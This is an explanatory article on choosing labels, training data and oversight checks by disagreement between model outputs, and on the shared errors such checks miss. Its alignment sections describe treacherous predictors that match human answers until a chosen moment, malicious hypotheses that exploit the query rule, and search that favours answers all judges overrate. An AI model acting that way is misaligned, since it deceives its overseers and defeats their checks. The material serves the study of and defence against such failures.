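# Selecting training and oversight data by disagreement between model outputs, and the errors it misses

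## What does it mean to select data by disagreement?

Selection by disagreement is a family of machine learning methods that compare several outputs for the same item and use the differences among them to decide what to do with it. The outputs may come from several models, or from one model that answers the same question several times. Developers use these methods to choose which examples a person should label, which a model should train on, and which answers someone should check before relying on them.

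Selecting data by disagreement is useful because people cannot label or check everything. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually takes biologists with doctorates. Language models have not ended the shortage of annotated data. In the winter of 2024–25, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025). Of the 138 who had at some point run short of annotated data, 94% agreed that it was still a limiting factor. Checking a deployed model's answers is also difficult because the model produces them faster than anyone can read them. People therefore need a way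 to decide which data to examine that takes little human effort. Disagreement meets this need because computing it takes extra model runs but no correct answers.

The oldest setting is active learning, in which the learner chooses which items a human should label. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop in which developers start with a small labelled set, select the most informative new items, have them labelled, retrain the model, and repeat until the budget runs out or the model stops improving. In the newer systems it surveys, a language model can choose the items and also label them in place of a human.

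In a toy example from Settles, a classifier trained on 30 points chosen at random from 400 in two overlapping clouds reached 70% accuracy. It reached 90% when trained on 30 points chosen near its own dividing line. The second approach is uncertainty sampling, which ranks items by how unsure a single model is about them. Romberg and colleagues found that it was the dominant strategy in the 33 recent projects they examined. Disagreement methods compare several outputs instead of relying on one model's confidence.

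Often the comparison runs across an ensemble, a set of models that developers train for the same task and whose outputs they compare or average. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one to decide what to show to people. They wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behaviour that is easy to recognise and hard to write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. From these preference comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, meaning a model that learns from human preferences to score another model's output. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

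P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats as the canonical basis for reward models. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. To choose that fraction, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons and sent out the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

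### One model many times, or many models

Inter-sample disagreement is the variation among several answers that one model gives to the same question. It arises because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a pool of up to 1,000 questions, asked a model each one ten times, and divided the number of distinct answers to each question by ten, so a question with four distinct answers scored 0.4. A person then wrote worked solutions to the highest-scoring questions (eight for a set of school mathematics problems), and these served as examples in the model's prompt.

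Inter-model disagreement means differences among the answers or scores that several models give to the same item. It can reveal errors that repeated sampling from one model misses, because all of that model's samples come from the same weights and carry the same gaps in training. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with two models that each confidently repeat a wrong answer to a factual question. The two answers differ, so comparing the models reveals a problem that resampling either one does not. If both models had given the same wrong answer, comparing them would not have revealed the error either.

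### What happens to the disputed items

Disputed items can be sent to a human to label, which is what active learning was invented for. The human supplies a fact from outside the models, so a false alarm wastes little more than some labelling time.

A developer can also train on the disputed items without asking people to label them. Sometimes the labels already exist, and the developer only has to pick a useful subset. In other cases, including many of the systems that Xia and colleagues describe, another model writes the labels, so the quality of the training data depends on that model.

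The remaining use does the opposite, discarding the disputed items and keeping the agreed ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had models decline the questions on which their samples conflicted most, and measured accuracy on the rest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical applications, calls the same technique "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". A developer can go further and train a model on the answers that its own samples agree on. This treats the agreed answers as correct without checking them against any outside source.

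A single system can also combine these uses. A hospital or moderation team that sends disputed answers to a reviewer usually also accepts the undisputed ones unread, so a scheme that looks like human oversight can rely heavily on trusting the models when they agree.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure for labels counts votes. If C models each choose a label and V(y) of them choose label y, the vote entropy of an item is

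vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂(V(y)/C), summed over the labels y

With five models, vote entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. Settles discusses vote entropy as one of the two main measures of disagreement for query by committee, the method that requests labels for the examples on which a committee of models disagrees most.

For numerical outputs, such as the scores of M reward models, the usual measure is the variance:

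variance = (1/M) Σ (r − r̄)², summed over the models' scores r, where r̄ is their mean

Reward scores have no natural unit, so the models need a common scale before a variance of raw scores means anything.

Vote entropy ignores how confident each model is. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a measure that takes confidence into account, and named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD:

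BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

For a yes-or-no question, a prediction of probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a comment breaks a forum's rules.

| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the two (bits) | BALD (bits) |
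|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 51% | 49% | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in each of the top three rows, so a method that used only the average would treat those comments alike. BALD picks out the comment on which the two models are nearly certain of opposite answers. It also distinguishes that comment from the 51–49 case, where vote entropy would be a full bit even though the models barely differ. The other committee measure in Settles's survey, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each member from the committee's average, equals BALD when the members have equal weight.

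The subtraction separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the item itself, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Two good models of a fair coin both give heads a 50% probability, and they would still do so after another thousand tosses. If one model gives 99% and the other 1%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a label would show which. The average entropy of the members estimates the aleatoric part, BALD estimates the epistemic part, and the two add up to the total entropy. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner that selects items by total entropy can keep requesting labels in the noisiest regions of the data, where it learns least from them.

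The word "epistemic" calls for some caution, because BALD in theory averages over every model that the data leave plausible but in practice averages over the few that someone has trained. Hamidieh and colleagues note that if those few are near-copies, a measure of this kind can stay small even when the model under test is wrong for the task. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) also objects that BALD targets uncertainty about a model's parameters, which may matter little for the predictions that anyone needs.

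Disagreement among models is also not a good guide to whether people find an item ambiguous. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared disagreement among models with disagreement among annotators on sentence pairs the annotators had labeled as contradiction, entailment or neither. The rank correlation between the models' vote entropy and the annotators' ranged from about zero to 0.28, depending on the dataset and the pool of models.

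### Free text needs grouping by meaning

All these formulas require a way to tell whether two outputs are the same. This is trivial when the outputs are labels, but sentences can give the same answer in different words. If one output names the capital of France as "Paris" and another says "It's Paris", a method that compares strings would wrongly count a disagreement.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring entropy over meanings, a quantity they named semantic entropy. The procedure first draws several answers from the model. A second, smaller model then checks each pair for entailment in both directions, given the question: if each answer implies the other, they go into the same group. Finally the procedure adds up the probability of the answers in each group c and computes

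semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups c

In their worked example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 in natural logarithms if these count as three separate answers. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33. When a model's probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group instead.

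The grouping step can also introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. On a different dataset, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings with a human rater's. A language model doing the entailment check scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on three indices, where 1 is a perfect match. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. These answers were compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

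Semantic entropy is also hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives it as exactly the aleatoric part of the uncertainty for one fixed model, and Hamidieh and colleagues likewise treat spread within a model as aleatoric and spread between models as epistemic. But spread within a model can occur even when the question is unambiguous. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one when asked which protein a cancer drug targets. The question has a single answer, which the model did not learn firmly in training. "Aleatoric" here means random given that model, which is weaker than the usual sense of noise that no further data could remove.

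### Agreed and wrong

Each item then falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the outputs agree and whether the answer the system would choose, such as the majority answer, is correct.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs disagree** | A reviewer spends time confirming it, or a filter throws away a good item | A reviewer can correct it, or a filter removes it |
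| **Outputs agree** | Nobody reviews it, and no harm follows | Nobody reviews it, and a filter keeps it as correct |

No rule of this kind selects the bottom right cell. In the forum example, two models that both give 99% have a BALD score of 0 whether or not the comment breaks the rules. Their vote entropy and variance are also 0, as is the semantic entropy of ten samples that repeat one false sentence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, add that a consistent wrong answer can also win the majority vote, so the system adopts the error and reports confidence in it. They expect models with different training to repeat the same error less often, so the size of the bottom right cell has to be measured, which requires correct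 answers from another source. Mickus and colleagues, for example, needed human labels to count the cases in which their models agreed on a label that people would not have chosen.

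## When does disagreement provably find the errors?

If one of the compared rules is always right, the rules cannot all agree on a wrong answer. Much of the theory of active learning uses this observation to establish when a learner can leave the items the rules agree on unlabelled without losing anything.

The theory treats learning as a choice among hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible item a label, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules that the learner considers at all. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that fit every label collected so far. Its region of disagreement contains the items on which at least two of these hypotheses differ. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, defines it for a version space V as

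DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}

If the true rule belongs to the class and every label is correct, the true rule fits every label and so stays in the version space V. All the hypotheses in V give the same label to any item outside the region of disagreement, DIS(V). The true rule is one of them, so that label is correct. Every error made by a hypothesis in V therefore lies inside DIS(V), and its error rate cannot exceed the share of items in DIS(V).

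### Query by committee

For most kinds of model, nobody can compute the whole version space. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed sampling from it instead. Several learners, the committee, train on the same labelled data, and the next query is an input that half of them call positive and half negative. If the committee is large enough, either answer cuts the version space in half and so provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no label can carry. Labels for random inputs carry less and less information as learning proceeds, because the surviving hypotheses already agree on more and more of those inputs.

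Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two. The algorithm draws a random unlabelled item, picks two hypotheses at random from the version space and compares their labels for the item. If they agree, it throws the item away. If they differ, it requests the true label and removes every hypothesis that does not fit. It stops once the number of agreements in a row exceeds

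t = (1/ε) ln(π²(n+1)² / 3δ)

where n is the number of labels requested so far, ε the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ the allowed chance of failure. After ten labels, with ε at 0.1% and δ at 5%, that is about 9,000 agreements. The algorithm therefore uses agreement on unlabelled items as its evidence that learning has finished. Freund and colleagues could prove this sound because they assumed a noiseless true rule drawn from the hypothesis class.

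Drawing the candidates at random also matters. Freund and colleagues describe a learner that must find two unknown thresholds and always picks a query that yields the most information. It can use every query on the first threshold, halving the version space each time, and never learn the second, so its error rate stays above a fixed level. They also recount an earlier attempt at handwriting recognition in which a program constructed its own queries. Many of the images it produced contained no recognisable character, so a person could not label them.

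### How many labels this saves

The simplest case is a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1. Items are spread evenly, and the true rule calls an item positive if it lies at or above some unknown point. The learner first requests the label of 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the learner queries 0.25 next; if it is negative, the learner queries 0.75. Each label halves the region where the remaining candidate rules disagree, so ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024 of the interval. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), a learner that gets labels for random items needs at least on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε, or about 1,000 labels for an error rate of one in 1,000.

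Other classes are harder, and the disagreement coefficient measures by how much. Let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true rule h* on at most a fraction r of items. The coefficient is

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

θ compares the share of items on which nearly correct hypotheses disagree with how wrong each of them is. For thresholds, θ is 2, because hypotheses within r of the truth can lie on either side of it and so disagree on a stretch of length 2r. For intervals, where the rule is "positive between a and b", Hanneke finds that θ is the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a), so it is 100 for an interval that covers 1% of the items. It is this large because a hypothesis can miss the true interval completely, put a tiny one anywhere else, and still be wrong on little more than 1% of items, so for any item, some of these hypotheses disagree about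 its label.

Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, set out the resulting label counts for CAL, an algorithm named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL requests labels only inside the region of disagreement and drops every hypothesis that gets one wrong. For a finite class of |C| hypotheses, up to constant factors,

CAL: θ · log(1/ε) · log(|C| log(1/ε) / δ)

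random labels: (1/ε) · log(|C| / δ)

These come to roughly 160 and 9,900 labels with 1,000 hypotheses, θ = 2, ε = 0.1%, δ = 5%, natural logarithms and the constants set to 1.

The saving disappears when θ is very large. Hira and colleagues give the example of n equally likely items and n hypotheses, each wrong on a different single item. All n items are in dispute, θ equals n, and the learner may have to label everything. This can also happen with realistic classes, such as decision trees. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, proved that θ for decision trees grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size if the data form a regular grid and no path through a tree tests the same feature twice. They also constructed datasets without this grid structure on which θ grows in proportion to the number of items,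 because for each item some tree flips its label and no other. A large θ increases the number of labels the method needs, but the labels on agreed items are still correct as long as the true rule is in the class.

### When the truth is outside the class

Now suppose the true rule is "positive between 0.3 and 0.9", while the learner still considers only thresholds. The first queries go to 0.5 (positive), 0.25 (negative), 0.375 (positive) and 0.3125 (positive). After ten queries, the surviving thresholds all lie between 0.2998 and 0.3008. They all wrongly label the items from 0.9 to 1 as positive, so the learner is wrong on 10% of items, while the thresholds disagree on fewer than 0.1%. The learner will never query above 0.5, because further queries only locate 0.3 more precisely. The labels collected so far fit a threshold perfectly, so they don't reveal the error.

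Thirty randomly chosen labels would include at least one from the neglected region with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. No threshold fits both a negative label there and a positive one lower down, so together the two labels would show that the class is wrong. Widening the class, for example to intervals, would also help. The same ten labels would then leave everything above 0.5 in dispute, because the interval's upper end could be anywhere in that range, and the learner would query there. This constructed example proves that selection by disagreement can miss a tenth of the data indefinitely, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

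A single correct label can do even more damage. If a CAL learner begins at 0.95 and receives a negative label, it discards every threshold at or below 0.95, including the best one, 0.3. It then searches only between 0.95 and 1 and ends with a rule that is wrong on 60% of items.

Agnostic algorithms avoid this because they do not assume that any hypothesis is right. Their target is an error rate of at most ν + ε, where ν is the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class. The first, A² (for "agnostic active"), keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each hypothesis's error. It drops a hypothesis only when its lower estimate exceeds another hypothesis's upper estimate, so a single mistake does not eliminate a hypothesis.

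Hira and colleagues' version of the algorithm selects by disagreement only while the disputed region covers at least 8θν of the items. In the interval example, θ is 2 and ν is 0.1, so the region would have to cover 160% of the items, which is impossible. The algorithm is protected in this case because it skips selection by disagreement and labels a random sample of all the items, including some between 0.9 and 1. It also takes ν as an input, so someone must know roughly how badly the class fits before labelling starts.

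Even then, the algorithm's target is the best threshold, 0.3, which is still wrong on everything from 0.9 to 1. An agnostic guarantee limits the learner's error relative to the best hypothesis in the class, so it doesn't remove errors that all the good hypotheses share.

Without the assumption, the number of labels needed depends on ν, the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class. Apart from factors that both bounds contain, random labelling needs about 1/ε² labels and A² needs about θ² log(1/θν) · (ν²/ε² + 1). With ε at 0.1%, the last factor is 2 if ν is 0.1% and 101 if ν is 1%, compared with 1,000,000 for random labelling. The advantage shrinks as ν grows, and no algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² term in the worst case. For two decades it was unclear whether every class could benefit, because the general bounds also contained θ or something like it. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning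 Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed that factor from the leading term, which proved that active learning reduces the number of labels needed for every class, by a factor proportional to ν. Its guarantee is again relative to the best hypothesis in the class. Another remedy, importance weighting, gives every item some chance of being queried and corrects for the unequal chances.

### Predicting a human's answers

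Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, faced a harder version of the same problem, because one wrong prediction may be disastrous and some of the hypotheses may be adversarial.

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Paul Christiano describes a predictor that imitates how a human would answer questions. It answers 100,000 questions a day, and the human has time to answer one. A day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. Christiano, whose 2017 experiment sent the most disputed video clips to human judges, asks which question the human should answer.

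Christiano measures errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the actual answer. Some acceptable predictor exists, and over any sequence of questions the system's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that predictor's. A day is good if its expected excess loss is less than 1 bit. A bad day therefore has at least 1 bit of expected excess loss spread over 100,000 questions, so choosing one question at random each day may use up as little as 1/100,000 of a bit on average. At this rate, using up all 10 bits can take 1,000,000 bad days.

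Selecting questions by disagreement works far better if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in 1,000 of them is acceptable. If the human answers the most contentious question each day, there are at most 1,000 bad days. Christiano doubted that any strategy could improve on this in the worst case, where many equally likely hypotheses each make one unusual prediction. The same arrangement makes the disagreement coefficient large, and each answer eliminates only one hypothesis.

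A neural network has no such list to inspect. A predictor may have a high loss on a question because the human's answer is unpredictable even for the acceptable predictor. It therefore has to be judged by how much its loss exceeds the acceptable predictor's, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that gap from the system's own output. The problem is harder when questions branch into others. To estimate how many 100-bit prime numbers there are, the human might ask the system how many begin with 0 and how many with 1, and so on down. An error far down the tree can then corrupt the top answer, even though nobody would ever have looked at the question where it arose. If the error reaches the top, comparing the predictors' answers level by level can trace it back to its source.

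Christiano required a solution to work even if the errors are adversarial. One reason is the exotic possibility that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation whose operators want to influence its answers. This hypothesis's predictions could match the human's answers on every question until a moment the operators choose. A human answer at that moment would refute the hypothesis, so the difficulty is asking the human in time.

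In a mixture of one good predictor and several malicious ones, a malicious predictor could also exploit the selection rule by disagreeing on some strange question so that the system shows it to the human. A follow-up scheme therefore takes questions as they arise instead of searching for contentious ones. When the predictors with good records disagree significantly, the human answers; otherwise the system gives the consensus prediction. A malicious predictor can still wait for a convenient question, but it cannot invent one. However, the system may have to stop and wait for a human at an awkward time. A weak search for disputes among questions likely to come up soon would reduce this problem.

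This is a form of "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner must either predict accurately or decline, and sees the true answer when it declines. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* illustrates it with 100 experts, one of them good. If the experts who have done well so far all give probabilities within ε of each other, the learner outputs one of their predictions, and otherwise it declines. The good expert is among them, so the output is within ε of that expert's prediction. In the simplest case, where the answers are fixed and each expert gives a definite answer, every dispute eliminates at least one expert, so the learner declines at most 99 times. *Reliable prediction* notes that such guarantees are hard to obtain for anything richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

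### Imitation without a second chance

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) extended the approach to a much larger class. Their imitator acts in place of a human demonstrator in a world that never resets, so there is no separate training period in which mistakes are harmless. It keeps a countable list of models of the demonstrator and updates the weight of each by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. The list could include every program that computes a way of acting.

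At each step the imitator ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. This set contains each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 60%, takes the second with probability 30%, and asks with probability 10%. If both models assign 50% to each action, it never asks, because they agree that the demonstrator's choice is random.

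Write w for the weight that the imitator initially gives the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time has an expected value of at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Since this is finite, the chance of a query must fall towards zero. The final theorem shows that if a dangerous event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator in control, as long as the true model remains in the top set and the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

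The bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01, and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the top set with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The bound on dangerous events also falls slowly. For very unlikely events, squaring the demonstrator's probability divides the bound by only about eight.

In a simulation, the imitator needed far fewer queries. It chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, starting with about half a million candidate models of the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left. The candidates included the true model by construction, so the simulation could not test what happens without it.

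Cohen then presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model that performs well but pursues some other goal, and acts against its developers when it can. Christiano replied with a difficult case, in which there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest. Every decision then looks alike, with one hypothesis against all the others, so the imitator has to query every time, and the number of queries grows as 1/w. For an exact model of a human, w would be minuscule.

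Cohen answered that early observations would eliminate a large fraction of the hypotheses at a time. After that, the overhead would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's. Christiano was not reassured, because that ratio is around 2¹⁰⁰ if the correct model takes even 100 more bits to write down than a treacherous one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule in the same discussion that does not need unanimity. It assumes that the true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ and that all malicious hypotheses together have at most ε (the symbols have new meanings here). For a yes-or-no decision, the system acts if all the hypotheses agree, or if one side outweighs the other by more than ε, in which case removing the malicious ones could not change the result. Otherwise it makes a query. The number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε)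 + ε/δ, which is about 17 for ε = 1% and δ = 0.1% with logarithms in base 2. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans, but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

### Keeping the right member

All these guarantees need at least one member of the set to be right and keep enough weight to count. Cohen and colleagues say the main weakness of their results is the requirement that the class include the truth, together with the choice of α. They accept that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person, and they find it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but they did not prove it. Cohen and Hutter (2025) later argued, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that several arguments for treating advanced imitators as an extinction risk are wrong, including one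 Christiano made in 2016. If they are right, hostile hypotheses are less of a worry, but a class can still lack the truth simply because nobody included it, as in the threshold example.

A rule that eliminates members after a mistake needs one member that is right on every item to guarantee that disagreement exposes every error. It is not enough for each item to have some member that is right. Suppose there are three experts, of whom the first is wrong only about law, the second only about medicine and the third only about tax. At the start, every error causes a disagreement. A legal question then eliminates the first expert and a medical question eliminates the second. The third now has nobody to disagree with, so its errors about tax go undetected. A committee that keeps all its members needs less, because it misses an error only if all of them make that same error on the same item.

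In practice a developer would have to replace the weighted list of hypotheses with a handful of trained networks. Kosoy suggested training a population of them and checking how well they agree, but acknowledged that this would have no formal guarantee. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated and probably vary less as they get larger. A dozen such networks could all leave out the correct hypothesis, in which case selection by disagreement would fail. Hubinger did not report a case of this happening.

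## Why can agreement not reveal a shared error?

When several models make the same mistake on an item, their outputs all shift together and the differences between them stay the same. Numerical scores show this most simply. Suppose J judges, which could be reward models or language models acting as graders, score an answer whose true quality is q. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into two parts, so that

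score of judge j = q + c + u_j

The shared part, c, is the same for every judge, and the private part, u_j, is specific to judge j. All these parts vary from answer to answer, average to zero over many answers, and are independent of one another.

The panel's average score is q + c + ū, where c is the shared error and ū is the mean of the private errors. Subtracting this average from judge j's score leaves u_j − ū, because q and c cancel, so the variance across judges depends only on the private errors. If q is 5, c is 2 and three judges have private errors of 1, 0 and −1, their scores are 8, 7 and 6, which have a variance of 2/3. Without the shared error, their scores would be 6, 5 and 4, with the same variance.

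Over many answers, this gives

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Adding judges shrinks the private term in the first line but does not change Var(c), which does not appear in the second line. Two panels might each have four judges, with each judge alone having an error variance of 1.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
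|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Mostly private errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The second panel has nine times as much disagreement, but the error of its average has about a third of the variance. A developer who preferred the panel with less disagreement would pick the worse one.

Judges also differ in how strict they are, and a judge can be stricter on some prompts than on others, so rescaling all the scores to a common scale once does not remove the difference. Afrin and Shihab show that these differences in strictness add to disagreement. If a judge is equally strict on every answer to a prompt, its strictness does not change which answer it ranks first, so part of the disagreement may not affect the choice between answers.

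Even private errors are harder to find through disagreement than they seem. If they are normally distributed with the same variance on every item, the variance across judges is statistically independent of their mean score, so the mean is no less accurate on the most disputed items than on the others. Disagreement is informative when items differ in difficulty and the judges' scores are further apart on the harder ones. It can also point to shared errors indirectly, if items with large private errors tend to have large shared ones too. Whether they do depends on the models and the data, and can't be determined from the scores alone.

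### The same scores fit different truths

One might hope that some cleverer statistic could separate c from q. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero over the possible answers to a prompt. (The zero average only keeps constant shifts in the offsets, where the model puts them.) Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and the shared error is c − h. The score of judge j in that world is

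(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

This equals the score in the original world. Anything a developer computes from the scores, including the disagreement, is therefore the same in both worlds, even though the shared errors differ by h.

Suppose every judge gives longer answers higher scores. Longer answers may really be better by that amount, or all the judges may overrate length. Both explanations predict the same score for every answer, so adding judges or grading more answers can't show which is right. That requires either an external anchor (a source of truth outside the judges, such as a human label or a test) or an extra assumption about how errors behave.

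If a researcher uses a stronger judge's score as an anchor, treating it as the true quality, any noise in that score enters the estimated error of every other judge. Independent noise with variance τ² therefore raises the estimate of Var(c) by τ², even though disagreement does not change. Afrin and Shihab remove this bias with a second anchor whose errors are independent of the first's.

The proof establishes a limit on what can be learned from scores, but it does not estimate c for any real panel. Even a small c can matter when a system searches many answers for the highest score, because the search favours answers that all the judges overrate.

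### How many judges a panel is worth

The loss from shared error depends on ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors. In the model above, ρ is Var(c) divided by Var(c) + Var(u). If σ² is the error variance of a single judge, the variance of the average's error becomes

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The average of n independent judges of the same quality has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

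effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where neighbours tend to give similar answers and ten interviews in one village are worth fewer than ten across the country. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The calculation is

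9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.56 here. A hundred judges with the same average correlation would have an effective number of 2.52. Kohli also calculated the effective number without assuming equal correlations between pairs, by dividing nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and got 2.16. If errors tend to cancel, ρ is negative and the effective number exceeds J.

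Disagreement alone is not enough to work out ρ, because disagreement also depends on σ². Suppose nine judges have an expected disagreement of 0.54. Their errors might have a variance σ² of 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.391, or a variance of 0.609 and no correlation. The error of the judges' average has a variance of 0.46 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

### Two models that answer yes or no

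Many checks use verdicts instead of scores. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse two models that each accept or reject the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept. False agreement occurs when both models accept the same false claim, so neither model flags it.

To find its rate, let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the false-agreement rate. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

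false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The error rates also set limits. Two models cannot be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong, and if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Coverage is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

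coverage = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they are wrong together on 0.5% of false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, they are wrong together on 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either model's accuracy.

| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Coverage |
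|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.3, which may look like a mild correlation, disagreement exposes only about half of the better model's errors. The reason is that with these error rates ρ cannot exceed 0.69, so 0.3 is already 44% of the way to complete overlap. Rearranging the formulas makes this explicit:

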